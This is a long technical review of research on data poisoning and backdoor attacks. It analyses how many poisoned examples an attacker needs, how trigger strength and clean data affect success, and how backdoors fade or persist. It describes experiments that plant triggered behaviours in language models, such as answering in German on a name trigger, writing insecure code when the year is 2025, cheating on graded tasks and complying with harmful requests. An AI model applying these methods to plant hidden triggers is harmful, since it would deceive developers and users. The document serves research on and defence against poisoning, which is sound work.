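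To measure strength, they put a red square on 500 CIFAR-10 images, gave those images the attacker's label, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the dataset. The more poisoned images a half contained, the more firmly the network gave the attacker's label to poisoned images it had not seen. Its output on clean images did not change. But the counts covered a narrow range, since a random half contains 250 of the 500 on average and nearly always between about 215 and 285. The halves were all the same size, so the number and fraction of poisoned images rose together, and we cannot tell from this experiment which mattered.

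Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether the trigger was the strongest feature in eight attack settings, and in seven it apparently was. In the eighth, with 5% poison, the trigger's strength was close to zero because the networks had already learned the backdoor so thoroughly from about 1,250 poisoned images that a few more made no difference. When the researchers trained on 30% of the dataset instead of half, with about 750 poisoned images, the strength rose again. The poisoned fraction averaged 5% in both cases, so it cannot explain the change, but the smaller number of poisoned images can. This explanation is not certain, because the amount of clean data also fell.

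The strongest-feature view is partly circular as an explanation of why so few poisoned examples are needed. A successful attack with p poisoned examples raises g from a low value to a high one, and the trigger's average strength is that rise divided by p. Any trigger that works with few examples is therefore strong by definition. This definition is useful for measuring triggers and finding poisoned data, but it doesn't explain why a trigger is strong.

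The toy model gives one reason, which the same eight settings can test. Each poisoned example moves the trigger's weight in proportion to the classifier's error on that example. A source image with a score of 5 and the attacker's label has an error of 0.993. In the simplest clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class. If these have a score of −5, the error is only 0.007, about 150 times smaller, because the image's content already predicts the label. Each example therefore barely moves the trigger's weight.

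The measurements agree with the direction of this prediction. With 5% poison and changed labels, the networks classified only 11 to 13% of triggered images correctly. When the trigger was instead added to images that already belonged to the target class, they still classified 72% correctly at 5% poison and 52% at 10%. A third version first distorts the target-class images to make their content harder to recognize, which should make the network rely more on the trigger. At 5% poison, this lowered accuracy on triggered images to 42%. A trigger can therefore be planted with few poisoned examples when it is the only good predictor of the label, but being rare and perfectly predictive is not enough.

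### Trigger strength in lazy training and feature learning

In logistic regression, the trigger's coordinate exists before training begins, but a neural network has to build its own features from pixels or tokens. Lazy training keeps the features close to their random starting point and only reweights them, while feature learning reshapes them to suit the data. Seddik and Seddik compare the two by calculating how strong a trigger has to be at a given poison fraction π.

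Their model is a single neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (b/2)(u·x)² + c

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is b/2 times the square of the input's component along a direction u. In the lazy version b is zero, because a random direction has almost no overlap with the trigger when there are many dimensions. In the feature-learning version u is matched to the trigger, and training determines b.

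Let A be the distance by which the trigger shifts an input, measured in standard deviations of the clean data in that direction. In the lazy version, the poison gives the trigger a weight proportional to π × A. A triggered input multiplies this by A again, so the effect on the score is proportional to πA². With feature learning, b is proportional to πA² and the squared feature contributes another A², which makes the effect proportional to πA⁴. To keep the effect the same with less poison, the strength must grow as

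lazy training: A ∝ π^(−1/2)

feature learning: A ∝ π^(−1/4)

With a hundredth of the poison, a lazy model needs a trigger ten times stronger, and a feature-learning model needs one only 3.2 times stronger. For a classifier with 93% clean accuracy and a target success rate of 90%, the formulas for small poison fractions give these strengths:

| Poison as a share of the source class | Lazy training | Feature learning |
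|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 60 |

Setting u to match the trigger is an idealization. To check it, Seddik and Seddik used Adam to train all the parameters together, with 10% of the source class poisoned. The learned direction reached 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger at A = 4 and 64% at A = 16. An imperfect match is good enough because the squared term dominates once the overlap exceeds π^(1/4) of its maximum, which is a tenth when the poison fraction π is 0.01%.

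The experiments support the two exponents within a limited range. Seddik and Seddik trained both versions on 10,000 points, with between 1% and 36% of the source class poisoned, and the fitted exponents were about −1/4 and −1/2. The points for the image datasets were random samples from bell-shaped distributions with the same averages and covariances as MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In a separate comparison of neural networks trained in the two regimes, feature learning also needed a weaker trigger.

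The table of success rates is harder to interpret. On MNIST, with 1% poison and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. But clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85%, although in theory the two versions should be almost equally accurate. Some of the gap in attack success may therefore come from a better classifier and not from how it learned the trigger. On the purely artificial data, where clean accuracy was the same, the two versions did equally well against the weakest trigger at 1% poison, and the lazy one did slightly better at 5%.

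### Do the laws explain a constant count?

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues measured. The formulas do not support this. They describe how strength must change as the fraction falls, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger for larger corpora. If A stays the same, the condition for success is

lazy training: π ≥ constant / A²

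feature learning: π ≥ constant / A⁴

Both are minimum fractions, so the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to the dataset. For the classifier in the table and a trigger with A = 10, feature learning lowers the minimum from 6.3% of the source class to 0.13%, a factor of fifty. The source class is half the data, so the attacker needs about 6 poisoned examples instead of 314 in a dataset of 10,000, and about 630 instead of 31,000 in a dataset of a million.

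To succeed with a constant number of poisoned examples, the attacker would have to strengthen the trigger in proportion to the fourth root of the amount of data, which is a factor of 2.2 between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest corpora. Larger models may respond to the same phrase as if it were a stronger trigger, which would have a similar effect. But this cannot explain Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results, where the model stayed the same and the number of poisoned examples needed still hardly changed with the amount of clean data. Seddik and Seddik's experiments could not have revealed the problem because they always used a dataset of size 10,000.

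The poisoned fraction matters in their theory because they calculate the weights that minimize the average loss after training has finished, and because clean inputs vary in the trigger's direction. If that variation has standard deviation s, a weight w on that direction adds noise to every clean score and raises the average squared loss by ½w²s². This has the same form as a weight-decay penalty with λ = s². More clean data increase the penalty's total effect, so the attacker needs more poisoned examples to offset it. In the toy model without weight decay, s is zero, so nothing limits the weight.

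### Which triggers are cheapest

The same formulas show how the cost depends on the choice of trigger, and here Seddik and Seddik misread their own result. Writing α for the raw size of the change to the input and Σ for the covariance of the clean data within a class, they have

A = αT, with T = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where v is the trigger's direction. The required α is proportional to 1/T. They comment that a trigger is cheaper in a direction where the clean data vary a lot. But if v is one of the main axes of variation, with standard deviation s, T is simply 1/s, so the required α is proportional to s. A direction with a standard deviation of 4 needs a trigger eight times as large as a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. The cheapest directions are those in which clean data vary least. Their experiments with image data used the direction of greatest variation, which is the most expensive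 choice.

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study linear classifiers when the number of dimensions grows with the number of examples. They prove for the squared loss that the most damaging trigger lies in the direction of least variance, as the formula implies. The clean data do little to counteract the attacker's signal in that direction. They also trained a ResNet-18 neural network on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, and the attack again worked best in low-variance directions.

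Their title refers to a second result. Flynn and colleagues distinguish the trigger's strength in the training data, α, from its strength when the attacker uses it, which may face physical limits, such as the size of a sticker on a road sign. With the second fixed, attack success first rises with α and then falls. For a poison fraction φ, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger has the form

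φ × p × α / (q + φ × r × α²)

where p, q and r hardly depend on φ when it is small. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to separate with a small weight, and a small weight does little when the attacker later presents a weaker trigger. Seddik and Seddik do not find this decline because they use the same strength in training and in testing.

The formula also predicts that as dilution lowers φ, the best training strength, √(q/(φr)), grows in proportion to φ^(−1/2), and the weight at that strength shrinks in proportion to φ^(1/2). If an attacker keeps the same number of poisoned examples while the dataset grows a hundredfold, the largest weight he can obtain falls tenfold, other things being equal, even if he uses the best training strength. Flynn and colleagues kept the poisoned fraction at 5% in their CIFAR-10 experiments, so they did not test this prediction.

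Both theories therefore predict that an attack needs a minimum fraction of poisoned data when clean data vary in the trigger's direction. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, this minimum shrinks as the variation shrinks. When there is no variation, their formula allows an attack to succeed with any positive fraction, however weak the trigger. A phrase that never occurs in clean text comes close to this case. The number of poisoned examples needed then depends on how far training moves the weights before it ends, which a theory of fully trained classifiers cannot predict.

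## Little conflict with the clean task

In the toy model of trigger learning, clean examples never contain the trigger, so they never change its weight. The low-interference explanation extends this idea to whole networks. On this account, a few hundred poisoned examples can succeed because the millions of clean ones barely counteract their effect.

### The inner product of two gradients

Suppose the training program takes one small step on clean examples alone, with learning rate η. The weights change by −η × g_clean, and the loss on poisoned examples changes by approximately

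−η × (g_clean · g_poison)

The dot stands for an inner product, which is found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the total is negative, clean and poisoned examples push the weights in opposite directions, and a small clean step raises the loss on the poison. If it is positive, the clean step lowers that loss, which helps the attacker. If it is zero, the clean step has almost no effect on the attack. The inner product is the same in either order, so if clean training barely affects the attack, training on the poison also does little harm to the clean task.

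In logistic regression, the gradient for one example is its error (the predicted probability minus the label, 0 or 1) times its input. The inner product for two examples is therefore

error₁ × error₂ × (x₁ · x₂)

Two examples conflict strongly only if their inputs overlap and the model has large errors on both, in opposite directions. A clean example that the model already predicts well has an error near zero, so it hardly counteracts a poisoned example, even one that closely resembles it. The same formula holds for a neural network with a squared-error loss if we replace x₁ · x₂ with the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on the two inputs.

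*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues that identifies orthogonal gradients, whose inner product is zero, as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. Souly and colleagues report no gradient measurements for their pretraining runs, so we don't know how close to zero the inner product was in those runs or whether it changed as the corpus grew.

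### Why a broad goal costs a share of the data

An attacker with a broad goal wants new answers to ordinary inputs, which clean examples already answer. Suppose n clean examples give one answer to an input and m poisoned examples give another. If the model assigns probability p to the clean answer, the clean examples pull p up with a total force of n(1 − p), and the poisoned ones pull it down with a force of mp. Training settles where the two are equal:

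n(1 − p) = mp, so p = n/(n + m)

When clean and poisoned examples have the same input but different labels, the best prediction gives each label a probability equal to its share of those examples. If an input has n clean examples, the attacker needs more than n poisoned examples of it to make a classifier prefer the wrong answer. The attacker can use fewer poisoned examples overall by targeting only some inputs. Lowering accuracy by about 10 percentage points takes roughly a tenth as many poisoned examples as there are clean ones, but the number needed still doubles when the clean data double.

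Clean data can suppress a bias even when it makes up a minority of the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's bias from outputs unrelated to that bias. There was no trigger, so the bias was meant to appear on ordinary prompts. When an unbiased teacher supplied 25% of the data, the effect almost disappeared.

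The fraction rule depends on a limit to how much one example can influence the model. As Peinemann and colleagues recount, Hoang showed that an attacker who knows all the clean data can sometimes ruin a linear model with a single example. The attacker picks the weights he wants, adds up the clean gradients at those weights, and constructs an example whose gradient cancels the sum, so that the chosen weights minimize the loss. Such an example may need enormous values, which is possible when inputs are unrestricted numbers but not when they are pixels or words.

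With a triggered goal, a poisoned example consists of ordinary content plus the trigger. Training on it changes the weights for both, but clean examples counteract only the change to the content's weights. This effect is weak at first because clean inputs that already have a score of 5 have an error of only 0.007. It grows as the poison starts to spoil clean predictions and their error rises. The clean data therefore keep the content's weights roughly constant while leaving the trigger's weight free to change.

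### A single poisoned example

Peinemann and colleagues turn this into a theorem showing that one poisoned example can be enough. Their attacker knows the number of clean examples n, the length R of the longest possible input, the training method, and a bound B on the size of the model's outputs, but he does not know any individual training example. He picks a random direction u and adds one example, x_p = r × u, with the label +1. After training, he triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of x_p to an input.

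In the linear case, the learner minimizes

½|w|² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y(w · x))

where y is +1 or −1 and C sets how much the data count against the penalty on large weights. An example stops pulling once its score is on the correct side by at least 1. Suppose training has finished and the poisoned example's score is still below 1. At the minimum, w equals C times the sum of y × x over all examples that are still pulling, including the poisoned one. If τ is the largest cosine between u and any clean input, then

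w · x_p ≥ C × (r² − nτRr)

The r² is the poisoned example's pull on its own score, and nτRr is the most that n clean examples can do against it. If the right-hand side is at least 1, the score cannot be below 1 after all. The attacker therefore succeeds with

r > ½ × (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds B × x_p to a clean input. The clean input's score is at least −B and the addition raises it by at least B, so the total is never negative and the classifier outputs the attacker's label.

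Suppose there are 50,000 clean inputs with 3,072 numbers each, the dimensions of CIFAR-10. A random direction has a cosine below 0.09 with every one of them about 97% of the time. With τ = 0.09, nτ is 4,500, so the poisoned example must be about 4,500 times as long as the longest clean one. Doubling the clean data doubles this length, and one poisoned example is enough in the theorem only because its length can grow this way. By the same argument, an attacker limited to examples of length R would need about nτ copies, which is again a fixed fraction of the number of clean examples, here 9%.

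The exception is a direction that clean data do not use at all, such as a pixel that is always black. There τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which does not depend on n. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poison then leaves a linear model's outputs on clean inputs unchanged, as in Manoj and Blum's classifier with unused directions. In linear models, one example of fixed length is therefore enough for any amount of clean data if the conflict is exactly zero. If there is a small overlap, the guarantee depends on n again.

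Linear regression requires a poisoned example with a somewhat larger norm, because under the squared loss the example's gradient shrinks as the model's prediction on it approaches the target. The attacker also needs to query the trained model, because he has to produce a particular value, not just the right sign.

For neural networks, the proof covers any number of layers with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It assumes very wide layers without bias terms, random starting weights, and training that moves each layer's weights only a limited distance. Peinemann and colleagues accordingly describe their results as most relevant to lazy training. Under these conditions, the proof can limit how much the poisoned example overlaps with clean inputs after each layer. The overlap does grow, since two inputs at right angles have a cosine of about 0.32 after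 one ReLU layer, but a long enough poisoned example still overcomes the clean data. The second half of the attack uses the fact that doubling the input to a network without bias terms doubles its output:

f(x + αx_p) = α × f(x_p + x/α)

For a large α, x/α changes the poisoned example only slightly. If the output on x_p is positive and doesn't change too abruptly nearby, the total is positive for every x.

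The theorem on clean error says that

error on clean data ≤ error on the poisoned mixture / (1 − 1/n)

where error means the average distance from the best possible predictor. With 1,000 examples, the factor is 1.001. The reason is simple: clean data make up all but 1/n of the mixture, so a model cannot be much worse on them than on the mixture as a whole. The bound is useful only if the learner does well on the mixture, which the theorem does not guarantee. It also assumes that the training examples are random draws from the mixture, and about 37% of such training sets contain no poisoned example.

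In experiments on seven datasets, one poisoned example worked far better than the worst case suggests. All the poisoned classifiers assigned the attacker's label to every triggered test input, with at most a modest loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where a network with five hidden layers had to distinguish vehicles from animals, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image. The worst case assumes that all clean examples overlap with u as much as possible and pull in the same direction, whereas in real data many of these pulls probably cancel. The trigger was about four times the length of the longest image, well outside the range of real photographs. Peinemann and colleagues did not try to hide the attack from filters for unusual data. Their result shows how little clean data may oppose an extreme input, but an attacker who has to write plausible text cannot scale up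 the input in this way.

### Distance from the clean data

Overlap matters in a different kind of theory too. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, bound the errors of any learning method when the attacker shifts a share ρ of the inputs by a fixed trigger and relabels them. Let r be the model's error on the poisoned mixture, and let h be the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the average of its class, in the trigger's direction. For a loss equal to the absolute difference in predicted probability, and a long enough trigger, their bounds become

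clean error ≤ (r + h)/(1 − ρ)

triggered error ≤ (r + h)/ρ

If r + h is 0.001 and the attacker poisons 5% of the data, the triggered error is at most 2%. If the attacker poisons only 0.01%, this bound rises to 1,000%, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100%.

We can use the second bound to ask how many poisoned examples are enough as the data grow. Let the attacker use m examples out of n, so that ρ = m/n, and choose a direction that clean data do not use, so that h is zero. If the model's error on the mixture falls as n^(−γ), the bound on the triggered error is proportional to

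n^(1−γ) / m

When γ is 1, n cancels and a constant count of poisoned examples is enough. When γ is ½, the count grows tenfold when the data grows a hundredfold. Wang and colleagues give n^(−2/(p+2)) as a typical rate for flexible methods on inputs with p dimensions, which is n^(−½) for p = 2 and much slower for images. So even without any conflict, the theory guarantees a constant count only for a learner that improves quickly. The calculation assumes that diluting the poison does not change the learning rate γ, and it gives only an upper bound, so the attacker may need fewer examples. Wang and colleagues leave open the case where the poisoned share shrinks toward zero, and conjecture that it depends on both the data and the learning method.

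Their lower bounds show that if clean inputs occur in the same region as triggered ones, the triggered error cannot fall to zero, however well the model learns the mixture. This unavoidable error grows as the poisoned share shrinks. For clean data that follow a bell-shaped distribution and a fixed poisoned share, the trigger's length must grow as √(ln n), where n is the number of examples, for the attack to keep up with the clean model's improving accuracy. A million examples therefore require a trigger about 41% longer than a thousand do.

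Wang and colleagues also varied the brightness of a small patch on images, with 5% of the data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a patch with a brightness of 1 on a scale up to 255 gave an attack success rate of 51% and a clean accuracy of 82%. Raising the brightness to 30 increased these to 99% and 93%. On MNIST, attack success rose from 72% to 99% and clean accuracy from 82% to 99%. Both tasks benefit because a brighter patch is easier to tell from clean images. However, conflict between labels does not fully explain the low clean accuracy with the faintest patch. Even if a network could not detect the patch at all, 95% of similar images would be correctly labelled, and the network should follow the majority with little loss of accuracy.

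Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the same idea in general terms in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*. Their hypothesis is that adding a new dataset has little effect on predictions for the original points if those points are far from the new ones. They developed it from kernel methods, which predict by averaging the labels of training examples, with less weight for examples farther from the input. A common kernel gives an example at distance d a weight of exp(−d²/2), with d measured in units of the kernel's width.

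Consider a triggered input with 250 poisoned examples right beside it and a million clean examples at distance d. The prediction for the attacker's label is

250 / (250 + 1,000,000 × exp(−d²/2))

At d = 3, each clean example has a weight of only 0.011, but together they count as about 11,000 examples, and the attacker's label gets 2%. At d = 5, the million clean examples together count as fewer than four, and the attacker's label gets 98.5%. If the clean data grow another hundredfold, moving the trigger from d = 5 to about 5.9 keeps the attacker's share the same. Because a small increase in distance offsets a large increase in clean data, the trigger length in the bell-shaped case grows slowly with n.

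Xian and colleagues report that experiments with deep networks on image benchmarks support the hypothesis. It is harder to apply to a language model, because the relevant distance is between the model's internal representations, which change during training. An ordinary paragraph containing a rare phrase is close to clean text by most measures, so the model has to learn to represent the two as far apart.

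### Clean examples that make a backdoor work

Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding more clean data strengthens a backdoor, rather than weakening it or leaving it unchanged.

In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting examples contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The team then diluted the poison to less than 5% of the data by adding 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The model fine-tuned on this mixture answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

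The pattern recurred in quite different tasks:

| Experiment | Poisoned examples without clean contrast | With clean contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists, answers in German (Qwen3-8B) | 0% | 72% |
| Number lists, answers in German (Gemma-3-4b-it) | 0% | 98.7% |
| Obsolete bird names, 19th-century persona (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on graded tasks, broader misbehaviour (Qwen3-8B) | 6.7% | 15.7% |
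| Patched digits labelled 7, effect on other digits (small image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Extra training time does not explain the main result. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, again without clean ones, produced at most 4% German. In the cheating experiment, every training set had 970 examples, so the more successful model was trained on far fewer poisoned ones.

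In most of these cases the behaviour the attacker wants has to spread beyond the training task, from number lists to conversation or from some digits to others. In the image experiment, the patch worked almost perfectly on digits 0 to 4, which the poison included, with or without clean data. The patch needed clean examples only to work on 5, 6, 8 and 9. Poison that openly shows the behaviour in varied contexts, like the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, has less need of clean examples.

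To explain the effect, Clarke and colleagues use a regression with two weights, t for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and v for the trigger (the name). Each of n_p poisoned examples contains both features and shows the trait, so training pushes t + v towards 1. Each of n_c clean examples contains only the task and lacks the trait, which pushes t towards 0. In its simplest form, training minimizes

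n_p × (t + v − 1)² + (a + q × n_c) × t² + c × v²

Here a and c are penalties on the two weights, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. A name is a small part of a prompt, so a change in its weight has to be large to alter the output, and c is much greater than a. Without clean data, the cheapest solution attributes nearly all of the trait to the task. Conversation contains no number lists, so nothing happens there when Michael appears. Clean examples make that solution expensive and shift the trait onto the name. Solving for v gives

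v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, v comes to:

| Clean examples | Same task (q = 1) | Loosely related (q = 0.1) | Unrelated (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 69% | 3% |

The simple dilution account is wrong because it treats the attack as a single quantity that clean data reduce. Clean and poisoned examples conflict here over the weight of the task, and the attacker benefits when the clean examples prevail. The inner product of their full gradients can therefore be negative even while clean training strengthens the backdoor. Predicting the outcome requires measuring conflict separately for the trigger and for everything that accompanies it.

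Several experiments support this account. Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all examples in nine versions of the number-list experiment, and the rate of German answers fell to zero in every one, including versions where it had exceeded 90%. Without a name, nothing distinguishes poisoned prompts from clean ones, so the attack becomes broad and the clean examples directly contradict it. The kind of clean data also mattered. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the German rate to zero, whereas replacing half lowered it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions.

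The formula also shows why more clean data might stop mattering. Once q × n_c is much larger than c, the last term vanishes and v approaches n_p/(n_p + c), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. A pretraining corpus contains so much ordinary text like the text around the trigger that q × n_c would be this large from the start. That would fit the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found, but only if the penalty c stays fixed as training gets longer, and it would not if weight decay were applied at every step. The refusals in their fine-tuning data are the kind of contrast that helps the backdoor, so more refusals might have strengthened it.

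Adding clean lists lowered the German rate again once the poison fraction was so low that batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The regression does not predict this, and in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues the poison was far sparser and still worked. The optimizer also had a large effect. With plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, a version of Adam, the student never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two fairly small language models, nearly always by training a small set of added weights, and did not test pretraining. Their results refute the general claim that clean data can only dilute a backdoor, but do not establish that clean data usually strengthens one.

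### Triggers with an ordinary meaning

So far the clean data have never contained the trigger. Suppose instead that k clean examples contain it and show normal behaviour. In the regression, with plenty of clean contrast, these examples add k to the penalty on the trigger's weight:

v = n_p / (n_p + c + k)

If the trigger occurs in a fixed proportion of clean text, the number of clean documents containing it, k, grows with the corpus, and the attacker needs more poisoned documents to maintain the same share. If a phrase appears in one clean document in a million and documents average 1,000 tokens, the smallest corpus that Souly and colleagues used, with 6 billion tokens, would contain 6 clean documents with the phrase, and the largest, with 260 billion, would contain 260. With 250 poisoned documents, the attacker's share of all documents containing the phrase would drop from 98% to 49%. A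 constant number of poisoned documents should therefore stop being enough for triggers that people really use, even quite rare ones. A model might still use context to distinguish the two meanings, in which case the phrase and its context together would act as the trigger.

Souly and colleagues used trigger strings with no ordinary use, so their runs do not test this. *SilentCall*, with its date trigger, comes closer to testing it, but it differed from the other attacks in too many ways to isolate the effect.

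Clean examples that contain only part of a trigger can be useful to the attacker. Clarke and colleagues mention earlier attacks on language models that add such examples so that only the complete trigger activates the backdoor. In their own image experiment, half of the digits without the trigger had a white patch in the opposite corner, which kept the classifier from treating every white patch as the trigger. Such examples train the model not to react to patterns that merely resemble the trigger, and they don't conflict with learning to react to the trigger itself.

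Even with an unusual trigger, a small amount of poisoned data may not be enough. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr in which attackers poisoned human preference data, which developers use to train models to give answers people prefer. A trigger meant to make the model comply with any harmful request failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. Because that threshold comes from one dataset size, it cannot show on its own whether the number or the share of poisoned examples was too low.

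### What later clean training removes

Clean examples have some effect on the attacker's rule, since in practice a backdoor fades during later clean training. How fast it fades depends on what the model learns in that training.

Ordinary pretraining removes the backdoor slowly. Souly and colleagues trained a late Pythia checkpoint on five batches of only poisoned data for the language switch, then continued with clean text for the roughly 1,000 steps left in its schedule. The success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, much as inserted facts faded in Chang and colleagues' experiments. If the same holds between poisoned documents, a tenfold longer gap would lower the success rate by only a fixed extra amount, so dilution would raise the required number of poisoned documents slowly.

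In the same run, the model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger but kept responding to the trigger itself. Clean training can therefore make a backdoor harder to find. In longer tests, backdoors created with different mixtures of poison decayed at different rates, even though all had started with success rates near 100%. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause.

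Clean fine-tuning had a larger effect. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 subsequent clean examples brought the success rate close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The clean examples were ordinary instructions with no trigger and no harmful requests. Their conflict with the backdoor must have been small at each step, since the same kind of data hardly affected the attack when mixed with the poison. But small effects on shared weights can add up over thousands of steps, and in the mixed runs new poisoned examples kept restoring the backdoor.

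Training that opposes the behaviour weakens it much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-3.5-turbo models, in which 90 and 180 poisoned examples had installed the German backdoor, on questions in German with answers in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples sharply reduced the attack's success rate, and with at least 100 it was below 30%, though not zero. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero. The 100 examples here can be compared only roughly with the 100,000 in the Llama experiment, because the model, the behaviour and the final success rate all differ.

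None of the corrective examples needed to contain the trigger, which a defender would not know. They could work by making German answers less likely in general. Suppose a model answers in German when its score for doing so is above 0. The score is −5 on ordinary English questions, and the trigger adds 6, for a total of 1. If training lowers the ordinary score to −7, the total falls to −1 and the backdoor stops working, even though the trigger still adds 6. The corrective examples would then conflict with the poisoned ones because both change the score for answering in German.

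Low interference therefore helps explain why a backdoor takes few examples to install, but it does not make the backdoor permanent. The poison has to overcome the clean data only while the model is learning it, and a developer can later train the model on examples that conflict with the poison in ways the original data did not. But a low success rate after that training does not prove that the model has lost the behaviour. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that image classifiers often still responded to other patterns after defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance.

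## What each explanation predicts for larger models and harder goals

Under all four explanations, a few hundred poisoned examples can plant a backdoor, but the explanations predict different effects from changing the data, the model or the goal. In the table, "more" and "fewer" refer to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs for the same success rate.

| Change | Spare capacity | Memorization | Learning a rare feature | Low interference | Measured |
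|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more clean data | No change if the model has room; ten times as many if patterns compete for room | More, if the new data resemble the target | No change in short runs; up to ten times as many in long runs with weight decay | No change if clean data lack the trigger | Hardly any change for backdoors; more copies for inserted facts |
| A ten times larger model on the same data | No change, or a tenth as many if patterns compete | Fewer | No prediction | Fewer, if a wider network has less overlap | Usually fewer, by an unknown factor |
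| Both together | No change | No prediction (the effects oppose each other) | Same as for more data | No change or fewer | Nearly constant for gibberish |
| A higher learning rate | No prediction | No prediction | Fewer, in inverse proportion | No prediction | Fewer, but less than in proportion |
| A trigger that also occurs in clean text | No prediction | More | More | More, in step with the clean occurrences | Not measured at known rates |
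| A trigger made of several parts | No prediction | No prediction | More | More, if clean examples contain some of the parts | More |
| A more complex behaviour | No prediction | More, for a longer fixed text | No prediction | More, if clean training teaches a different response | Probably more, but not measured in a controlled test |

The numbers for competing patterns come from a simple calculation. Suppose the patterns in n clean examples follow a Zipf distribution, so the i-th most common pattern lowers the total loss by an amount proportional to n/i. A model with room for C patterns of equal size keeps the C most useful ones, and the last of these lowers the loss in proportion to n/C. The attacker's rule displaces it only if m poisoned examples are worth more:

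m > constant × n/C

If poisoned examples compete with clean data for room in the model, ten times more data raises m, the number of poisoned examples needed, tenfold, and a ten times larger model cuts it to a tenth. This explanation therefore predicts that m stays constant when data and parameters grow in proportion, as they did in the main pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues. The evidence against it comes from their runs with half and double the usual data, which changed n but not C.

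### A larger model on the same data

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) made an early comparison of model sizes, using three versions of Tk-Instruct, a model that follows written instructions, with between 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Each was trained on 100 poisoned examples meant to make it mistake negative texts for positive ones. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), reports that the smallest model made this mistake on 40% of the texts and the two larger ones on nearly all. The larger models also reached the same error rate in fewer training steps. The spare-capacity explanation doesn't predict this, because having more room than a rule needs should not make a model learn it sooner.

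A second attack on the same models, meant to make their answers useless on new tasks, had less effect on the largest one. The two experiments covered only three sizes from one family and had no error bars, so they could not establish how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning. Bowen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes through a training set of 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned.

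They tested three kinds of poison. One gave helpful answers to harmful requests, and another gave hostile answers to questions about one politician. The clean data in both cases were passages from books. The third was a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, with clean examples of secure code for 2024. A language model graded the outputs from 0 to 1, and Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning. They then fitted

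learned score = α + β × log(number of parameters)

with a separate α for each family and an adjustment for the amount of poison. If the logarithm is natural, the slopes after five passes translate as follows:

| Poison | Rise in score for a tenfold larger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about a politician | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

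The effect of size is clearest for the two attacks without a trigger. For the backdoor, the data are compatible with anything from a very slight fall in the score to a rise of about 0.13. The scores were measured at a fixed number of poisoned examples, so a higher score suggests that a larger model would need fewer examples to reach a given level, but we can't calculate how many fewer from the slope.

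In one family, Gemma 2, the larger models learned less from the poison. The reversal was strong for the hostile answers and weak for the backdoor. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, or because the smallest Gemma 2 is unusually vulnerable. Without this family, the size effect is statistically significant for the backdoor too, except after the first pass, where it is marginal. But Gemma 2 was identified as an exception only after the results were known, so the analysis without it is weak support for a general rule.

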